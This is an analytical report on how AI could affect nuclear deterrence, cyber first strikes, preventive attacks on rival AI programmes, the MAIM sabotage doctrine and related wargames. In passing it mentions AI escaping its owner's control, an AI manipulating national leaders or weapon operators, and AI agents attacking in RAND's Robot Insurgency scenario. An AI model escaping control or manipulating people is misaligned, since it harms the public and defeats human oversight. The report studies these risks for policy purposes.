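The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead and the interceptors failed independently, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping each warhead. It could engage only 11 warheads this way, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. Russia could launch hundreds of warheads, along with decoys that cost much less than interceptors.

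AI could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, though a rival could mislead it by behaving differently in tests. Winter-Levy mentions an American missile-defence plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle bombs into ports or send them by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

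The strongest case that AI could overcome these limits is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage instead. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a defence with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years.

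The example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts roughly a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even tenfold looks optimistic. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up about 50 to 70 percent of spending, so eliminating both with AI would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and suppliers. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing.

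A rival would also see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and could respond by building more missiles or putting its forces on higher alert. It would have much less warning if the leader's AI just became better at analysing pictures and signals the leader already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that very fast AI progress could open dangerous gaps of this kind if the leader advanced faster than its rivals could adapt. Pimpale expected AI to be capable enough in the mid-2030s, but at the pace METR measured in 2026, that may happen years earlier. Factories and launch sites would then be the main cause of delay.

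### A first strike by computer

An attacker might target the systems that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response, rather than the weapons themselves. The American system has more than 150 parts, from infrared satellites to flying command posts. AI that is very good at finding software flaws might get into some of them. Winter-Levy regards this as the most uncertain part of the question.

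Nuclear powers can disconnect vital systems from outside networks, use several kinds of software and keep codes on paper. An attacker would need to stay inside a rival's network unnoticed for a long time. A rival that noticed the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network, only on a model built from what it had learned. Even cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

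A more ambitious attack would disable warning systems, communications and the weapons themselves in one cyber strike, perhaps without killing anyone. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had such broad effects: attackers cannot predict the results well, secrecy rules get in their way, and they have too few experts. He expects AI agents to ease mainly the shortage of experts. That could make large attacks on power grids or banks much more likely. A disarming strike depends more on predicting the results, since the attacker could lose several cities if one part of the strike unexpectedly failed.

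Damage from a cyberattack is also often temporary. Fearon concludes that the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government before the rival restored its systems. To destroy the weapons, the attacker would still have to find the submarines. A cyber strike is therefore more plausible as a way to gain time for a conventional or nuclear attack than as a substitute for one.

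### When several powers have comparable AI

If rivals have equally good AI, each can use it to attack and to defend itself. On land, Fearon expects defenders to gain more, because attackers must cross open ground and AI would make them easier to see and hit. If each side also feared that the other had hacked its computers, both might hesitate to start a complicated operation. He calls this a mild force for peace.

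The balance in cyber conflict is harder to judge. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose when and where to strike and may need only one success, but defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn found no single answer, because AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

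Fearon thinks that AI powers would deter each other much as nuclear powers do now. AI might give them new ways to harm each other's populations from a distance, but nuclear weapons already threaten their cities. The main objection is that a cyber weapon often works only while it is secret, so its owner cannot safely demonstrate it, whereas governments can count warheads and know what they do. Lohn lists other features of cyber conflict that make deterrence difficult, such as doubt about who carried out an attack and what the attacker meant to signal.

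This objection matters less between nuclear powers than it first seems to. They don't need to show each other their AI weapons as long as each is confident that its own nuclear forces would survive. Secrecy becomes dangerous when one side suspects that hidden AI has compromised those forces. The objection is strong for states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, because they have no such protection.

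### Faster decisions and accidents

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. One fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. A government that feared a disarming strike might launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let a computer decide whether to launch. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers would then have to take increasingly ambiguous signs seriously.

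Suppose that during a crisis a real attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day. The warning system detects every real attack, but it also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 9 percent of alarms are then real. If better AI cut false alarms by 90 percent, half of all alarms would be real. If a computer launched at every alarm, half of its launches would still start a war by mistake.

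States may still automate nuclear launches because doing so can make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) argues that a leader who gives up control over a launch can signal resolve more convincingly than one who could still back down. The usual remedy is to keep a human in charge of launches. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and have no way to hold each other to it. Some precautions against a first strike also add risks. Missile trucks crash more often when they drive faster, and a commander with authority to launch might use it in error.

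*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries take when they put AI into nuclear systems. A government that wrongly thinks it is behind might therefore install an unreliable system sooner than a better-informed government would.

### A third or fourth power

Two powers form one pair of rivals, three form three pairs and four form six. A state with two strong rivals may want enough weapons that would survive an attack to deter both together. Each rival will then see an arsenal larger than needed to deter it alone, and may build more weapons in response. A third power could also disguise a cyberattack as another state's work.

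Additional nuclear powers can also make a first strike less attractive. If China disarmed the United States, Britain and France might still retaliate under the NATO treaty, though Pimpale considers it extremely unclear whether they would. To be safe, China would have to disarm them as well.

AI could increase the number of nuclear powers by helping states build weapons secretly, or reduce it by helping others catch them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models this as a race between tools for hiding a programme and tools for detecting one. It assumes that a programme has a 50 percent chance of being caught when the two kinds of tool are equally advanced. On that assumption, if three states tried independently, the chance that at least one escaped detection would be 88 percent.

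### Groups outside governments

Deterrence works poorly against a group that has no territory to strike or whose members are willing to die. Fearon therefore worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons than about one great power disarming another. He assumes that some of the world's eight billion people would release a deadly pathogen if AI made it easy.

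A group that knows how to make a weapon still has to produce and deliver it, which is hard to do on a large scale without being noticed. A pathogen that spread by itself would remove much of this obstacle, though experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective one. AI could also speed up vaccine development, but people would have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines while the disease was spreading.

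Cyberattacks need less equipment. Lohn notes that terrorist groups have so far shown little technical skill, while some criminal gangs are large and capable. Good AI agents could supply the missing skill, and groups with clear aims but few experts are the most likely to benefit. How soon they get such agents depends on who controls access, and open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones.

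The danger of AI-designed pathogens gives rival governments a reason to cooperate. Washington and Moscow worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons even while threatening each other with them, and Fearon thinks that the United States and China might do the same for these pathogens. This would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because the same research produces medicines and many more laboratories would need monitoring.

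### Weapons that nobody has invented

All these assessments concern known kinds of sensors, missiles and computer attacks. Fearon tries to go further by arguing that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or predict a general's coin toss before it happens. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be too hard for any computer. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he also thinks AI could work as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. Winter-Levy is not sure that combining the data is impossible, but agrees that it is very hard.

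Such limits rule out certainty, but not an unknown way of detecting submarines. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or the people who operate its weapons. The submarine forecasts also look 20 years or more ahead. If AI made research ten times as fast, the leading power could do 20 years' worth in two, while a rival without such AI would still work at the old pace.

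## Would states attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme?

A government that feared such a lead could attack the rival's AI programme before it designed the new weapons. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that such a preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

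### When an attack looks worthwhile

In a framework developed at RAND, a government has more reason to attack if it expects a large and harmful shift in the balance of power, if an attack would prevent that shift, if attacking would bring it little harm or expense, and if conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes extreme demands the rival might make once it was stronger, which is the fear behind the commitment problem.

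For AGI, the expected shift in power depends on how powerful the technology is and how fast it spreads. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes a finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AGI takes years to spread through a country's economy and armed forces, its rivals have time to catch up and less reason to attack. The short lags measured so far between American and Chinese models therefore reduce the pressure to attack, as long as leaders expect the lags to stay short.

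Whether an attack would work depends on how developers build AGI. If they need a few enormous data centres, the attacker has only a few targets. Burdette and Demelash suggest building "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that the loss of one site would not stop the work. An attack could also do the attacker far more harm than good, since both China and the United States could answer with nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might still "roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of an enemy committed to their destruction and thought they could use force without starting a general war. Few governments are likely to believe both things at once, which is probably why the overall risk is low.

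A monopolist may be more dangerous than a government trying to stop the first AGI, because the monopolist would already know what AGI could do, while the government would have to act on a forecast. The monopolist might also have new weapons that made an attack easier. But the United States was in a similar position in the late 1940s and did not attack. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general, including those short of war.

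Leaders will probably have to decide whether to attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme without knowing how powerful AGI will be. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, this uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong. The uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

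Because leaders' beliefs matter, anyone who advises governments faces a dilemma. Clark points out that informing leaders about powerful AI seems obviously right, but the leaders who take it seriously are also the most likely to attack.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states would threaten sabotage as a matter of course, and this could keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

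Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into four steps:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will probably be able to dominate the world.
2. China would rather risk a war than let the United States do this.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back, and neither war nor an all-out race follows.

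The roles could be reversed if China took the lead. MAIM's supporters most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They add that even the leader's allies would be alarmed, because the AI might escape its owner's control and threaten them too.

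A state that detected such a project would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if its rival carried on. The table shows this escalation ladder and a difficulty critics see at each step.

| Step | What the attacker does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the rival's progress | The rival may suspect theft of its methods |
| Covert sabotage | Damages a model during training | The developer can return to an earlier copy |
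| Open cyberattack | Disables computers or power | The rival may retaliate |
| Physical strike | Destroys data centres | The rival may have nuclear weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | The conflict may get out of control |

A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model's weights is arguably also sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Unlike other forms of sabotage, it leaves the attacker with better AI.

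Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to make this less dangerous. States would tell each other which projects they considered threatening and how they might respond. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians, and allow inspections, so that rivals could distinguish a dangerous project from a consumer service. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM would need no treaty, but that more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

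The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can retaliate after a first strike. But under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has the weapon. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say MAIM should not have to meet the standards of nuclear deterrence. They want it to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on an arrangement they can verify better.

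### Can a state see what its rival is building?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other well enough. Spies and satellites can count data centres, but AI may advance through new algorithms or model designs that leave no visible trace. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to understand in time. They would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. Surveillance is also provocative, because a spy who can check a rival's progress can steal its secrets.

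When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek published the model for anyone to download, but a secret state project would be much harder to follow, especially if the government spread false information to make its programme look weaker than it was.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes a planned national cloud computing service for a superintelligence project, and sabotages it. In another, American agencies miss a new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Each side might also attack because it expected the other to, even if neither was close to a breakthrough.

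Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and cyber commands will prepare attacks on data centres whatever doctrine their governments adopt, and that MAIM would at least add inspections and agreed warnings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that abandoning MAIM would make a race safe, but it overlooks that the doctrine would make it harder for a government to wait for better information after a false alarm. A government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects loses credibility if it delays.

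Even a state with good intelligence on a rival's AI programme may not attack it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to track American projects closely, since American companies probably can't keep its spies out. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore know what an American company was training and not regard it as a threat.

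### Red lines and timing

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

- The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the red line.
- It can explain the red line clearly.
- The rival believes that it is able to carry out its threat.
- The rival believes that it is willing to do so.
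- The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
- The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks a usable red line. Fully automated AI research comes very late, perhaps just before superintelligence. Developers also approach it gradually, giving AI a little more of the work each month, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. They may not be aiming for it, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. They can also improve a model considerably after its initial training, which makes an early inspection unreliable.

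A rival may also have too little time to act. Suppose a recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, and a rival needs two months to notice it, one to decide what to do and one to prepare an attack. The rival has two months to spare. But if the recursion takes six weeks, it is over before the rival notices. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could use MAIM's inspections to enforce earlier red lines if a red line at recursion proved too late.

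Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to admit inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it knows that its rival has crossed a line, and it may need inspections to know that. The state could threaten some other action until its rival admitted inspectors, but that would look like blackmail and the rival might refuse.

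Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect behaviour. However, a power grid failure is obvious even if nobody has defined a threshold in advance, and AI research may have no comparable moment. Rendall and colleagues argue that early signs of self-reinforcing progress are already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers, yet no state has treated ordinary AI development as an emergency.

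Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, and a state would have time to respond. The Acheson–Lilienthal report used similar reasoning when it proposed taking all dangerous atomic work away from governments. Drawing the line this early would mean giving up a lot, because the same chips run useful AI services. Governments that don't believe in superintelligence would see little reason to accept that.

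### What sabotage could achieve

An attacker might do less damage than it hoped. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could resume from a saved copy. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread among many owners, who could switch off their machines when an attack began. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres, train models elsewhere or move the work underground. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, mutual sabotage slowed both sides but did not stop either.

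Hendrycks and Khoja think this underrates the attacker. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. A powerful state could also block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting everything would take time and money that the developer needs to stay ahead.

Sabotage is useful to a trailing state only if it delays the leader by more than the leader's margin and the leader doesn't respond in kind. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight months, the attacker ends up two months ahead. If each side delays the other by eight months, the original leader is still six months ahead.

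The threat of sabotage may also fail to persuade a state to stop its AI programme, even if sabotage works well. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state is essentially as badly off if it gives up its programme as if it loses it to sabotage. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100 and a continued balance of power at 60. If successful sabotage only restores the balance, the state should race even when sabotage is 99 percent certain to succeed, because the worst outcome is the same 60 it would get by stopping.

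Sabotage can deter this state only if a failed race leaves it worse off than stopping. If the race has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the expected gain is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Failure has an 80 percent chance, so the extra loss from failing has to be more than 8 / 0.8 = 10. If the chance of success is 50 percent, the extra loss has to be more than 40. This loss could come from wasted investment, falling behind a third country or a wider conflict.

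Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would face such costs. It would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, and protecting its projects while refusing inspections would give rivals better evidence of its intentions, which could justify stronger measures. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop the race, since a state might choose safer methods if automating its research was especially likely to provoke sabotage. This aim is more modest and more plausible than preventing superintelligence.

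### The risk of escalation

The threatened attacks most likely to work are also the least credible. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even computer sabotage could be very risky for China. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr, summarising his work with Rehman and Mueller, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's AI projects for signs of danger.

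Covert sabotage seems safer for the attacker because the victim may not know who did it, but an anonymous attack is an unreliable warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, since the project fails either way. But they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The victim of an anonymous attack might blame an accident or the wrong country, and an attacker that identified itself would lose the protection of secrecy.

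The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is coercive, and that rivals who disrupt it are defending themselves. Most governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, just as nuclear deterrence came to be accepted though it would have seemed absurd in 1930. Until then, a government that attacked an AI project would probably struggle to justify the attack to its allies and its own public.

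In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, although it had no nuclear weapons. But the data centres were outside American territory and the fighting had already begun. Starting a war by striking data centres inside China or the United States would be a much bigger step.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic about the alternative than most of their critics. They write that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable", and that a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models. This is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. Much of the difference arises because Hendrycks and Khoja expect national security officials to recognise superintelligence as a threat to their country's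 survival, whereas Burdette and Demelash argue that the risk of war depends on whether officials see it that way.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, sets out three ways for a state to discourage attacks on its AI programme. It can protect the programme so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by sharing information or technology. Threats of retaliation are least convincing against cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations that the attacker can deny, so protecting the programme and making peace more attractive matter more in those cases.

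Mazarr combines all three approaches in his proposed "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would use new AI capabilities with restraint and work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also make its AI infrastructure harder to attack, avoid falling far behind the other, and preserve enough ways to retaliate that an attacker could not expect to go unpunished.

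He admits that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. The plan also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually. New drugs need trials and new machines need factories, so he expects many advantages to take years to develop. In the meantime he expects a series of smaller emergencies, in which criminals misuse AI or a model causes harm on its own. Better cyber defences and disaster planning would help with these, but bombing a rival's data centres would do little.

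Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also emphasises resilience. In nuclear planning, a force "rides out" an attack if it can absorb the first blow and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly hard to knock out, and to develop defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. It therefore depends less than Mazarr's plan on gradual progress, though a sudden breakthrough could still overwhelm the defences.

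Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that rivals can stop a bid for dominance, whereas Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, wants them to be secure so that rivals have less to gain by attacking. If the United States protected its data centres while China believed in MAIM, China might conclude that an American bid for dominance was coming and attack before the protections were finished. A gradual, openly announced programme of protection would be less alarming than a sudden one. Some protective steps would also make it harder for each country to follow the other's progress. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, but also wants both sides to be well informed.

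Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its AI projects and conceals their progress. This would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, and they doubt it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. But it would deprive China of information that might reassure it.

### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

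Sarah Kreps gives a reason to worry about an attack even if AGI itself would not upset the balance of power. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states are unsure how capable their rivals' systems are and how rivals intend to use them, so they may misjudge each other. AGI could later reduce such misunderstandings by helping governments predict events. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, although states also have ways to manage the uncertainty.

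Her argument fits the cases in which governments have attacked or considered attacking nuclear programmes on doubtful evidence. But Burdette and Demelash's finding about rapid change, like bargaining models, counts against speed. A shorter period of doubt leaves less time for a mistake, but it also makes each warning more urgent and gives leaders less time to check it. The editors of the volume in which Kreps writes suggest that the answer may depend partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. It probably does, since a leading state that shares its progress also helps its rivals catch up. If rivals could agree to a slow race with regular exchanges of information, they would remove some of the doubt without the dangers of speed.

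### The threefold danger of a race

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence. A country might lose the race, start a preventive war or lose control of the AI it builds. A government that fears losing has reason to cut corners on safety, and a rival that sees this has a further reason to attack.

There are several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over a rival's AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States also seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The disbelief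 that now makes war less likely could therefore disappear quickly. While it lasts, it also makes losing control of AI more likely, because governments that think superintelligence is fantasy will do little to prevent that.

War could also come from confusion about who is stronger. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already weakened its forces, and both sides could then expect to win. Rendall and colleagues worry about Taiwan partly because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

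They also think the United States can still avoid provoking a race, because China does not seem set on one and Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. They recommend that countries share research on keeping AI under control, even with rivals. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Safety research is easier to share than computing power or models, but some of it might also help a rival build more capable AI.

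### Three beliefs behind the disagreement

Most of these authors agree that an unrestrained race would be dangerous. They differ on whether the threat of sabotage would help, largely because they disagree about a few facts.

| Disputed belief | More favourable to MAIM | Less favourable to MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| How suddenly a lead becomes decisive | Perhaps within months of automating AI research (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Gradually, and unevenly across fields (Mazarr) |
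| How visible progress is | Visible enough, and inspections would help (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Too hidden or too gradual to justify an attack (AI Frontiers, MIRI) |
| How fast a programme recovers from sabotage | Slowly, because large data centres and chip supplies are vulnerable (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Fairly quickly, by rebuilding or moving the work (Wildeford and Delaney) |

MAIM depends on a particular combination of these beliefs being true. States have little reason to risk an attack if a lead becomes decisive only gradually, and they may not notice in time if it becomes decisive very suddenly. Sabotage is most useful between these extremes, when the danger is great but takes at least several months to develop. The fast progress METR measured makes slow change less likely, but it doesn't show that one country will suddenly pull ahead, since its rival can improve at the same pace.

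The damage also has to fall within a certain range. An attack achieves little if the victim recovers in weeks. One that sets the victim back by years might preserve the balance of power, but the victim would be more likely to treat it as an act of war. It isn't clear that any form of sabotage is both strong enough to stop a determined state and mild enough for that state to tolerate.

A state that falls behind may also be able to recover. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could probably steal an American model even if its own developers could not match it, and that nuclear powers could protect their ability to retaliate. A government that believed this could accept second place for a time. But a government that believed the first superintelligence would end its independence could not accept that, and might attack a project that its rival still regarded as ordinary business.

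## What crisis exercises and written scenarios show

Whether a government would attack a rival's AI programme depends heavily on what its leaders believe, and no leader has yet had to make that decision. Researchers have therefore presented officials and experts with invented crises and recorded what they advised.

RAND has run many crisis exercises in its "The Day After" format. It used the format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AI version, Day After AGI, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, staff present possible courses of action, and the committee recommends one. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, with more than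 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players per session. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

### Two Moonshots

The Two Moonshots scenario begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the scenario.

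If both claims were true, the United States would have a monopoly on AGI and perhaps less than a year to use it. But the players could not tell whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be. They also disagreed about what danger the United States would face if China got AGI first.

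Players' views of the first-mover advantage determined how seriously they took options that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently.

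This supports Mueller's view that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. It is less clear that the beliefs caused the players' advice. Players also arrived with opinions about China, and those who already favoured a hard line may have found it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that someone who expects AGI to be both decisive and hard to control should not race, but the exercise gives little idea of what real officials with both beliefs would advise.

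Most of the players' suggestions were meant to speed up AI development. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. US officials might see each step as modest, but Chinese leaders could see the steps together as the start of a national race.

### Open models, unknown attackers and a rival in the lead

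RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses the leverage it had in the first turn.

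This loss is written into the script, so it isn't evidence of how governments behave. But it is realistic, because at the lags measured between closed and open models, a real cabinet might have less than a year between the first turn and the second.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents carry out the attack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times, and the players struggled to establish who was responsible. That is a serious problem for any policy based on retaliation, because threatening a state cannot deter an AI system that no state controls.

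RAND also studied domestic economic disruption, publishing observations from 26 games in November 2026. Participants listed what governments would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control all came under threat. A country with a growing lead in AI might go through such an upheaval before it could use its new wealth abroad. Models of a growing lead largely leave out this possibility.

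RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, from March 2026, puts a rival ahead in AI for cyber operations, so American players have to think as the side that is behind. Breakwater, a two-player game that followed in April, is about preventive action under uncertainty. The rival's actions are scripted in Cyber Surprise's committee format, whereas in Breakwater a second player can respond to the first player's moves. American policymakers may still need to rehearse the decision about preventive action more fully. In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI effort.

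### Games with several sides

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play at least four governments or technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Tencent. Looking back on 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that teams spied on each other and used cyberattacks in most games. Technology companies usually ended up in a race, and cooperation was difficult. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so there were several winners.

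The last result fits the short lags measured between real developers, but the game's rules may have helped produce it. Teams that start close together and can steal from each other will often finish close together. The findings also rest on the facilitators' impressions, not on a controlled comparison of games. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as explore possible futures, which gave them a reason to make the dangers vivid.

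CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The developers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can react to the players' moves, and it may be less likely than an American player to assume that Beijing thinks like Washington. But China carried out those operations in ordinary times, so they may be a poor guide to what it would do if it expected to fall permanently behind.

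In October 2025, the Hoover Institution held a panel on AI crises between the United States and China. Specialists on China and crisis simulation discussed how AI might calm or escalate a conflict. They did not play a crisis game or have to choose a course of action, so the event produced expert opinions but no evidence about decisions.

### How much the results can support

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Who decides the rival's moves |
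|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Officials and experts, as the US Principals Committee | Script |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Officials and experts, as the US Principals Committee | Script |
| RAND's European exercises | 3 | 15–20 senior officials per session | Script |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Teams playing states and companies | Other teams |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Members of Congress | AI agent |

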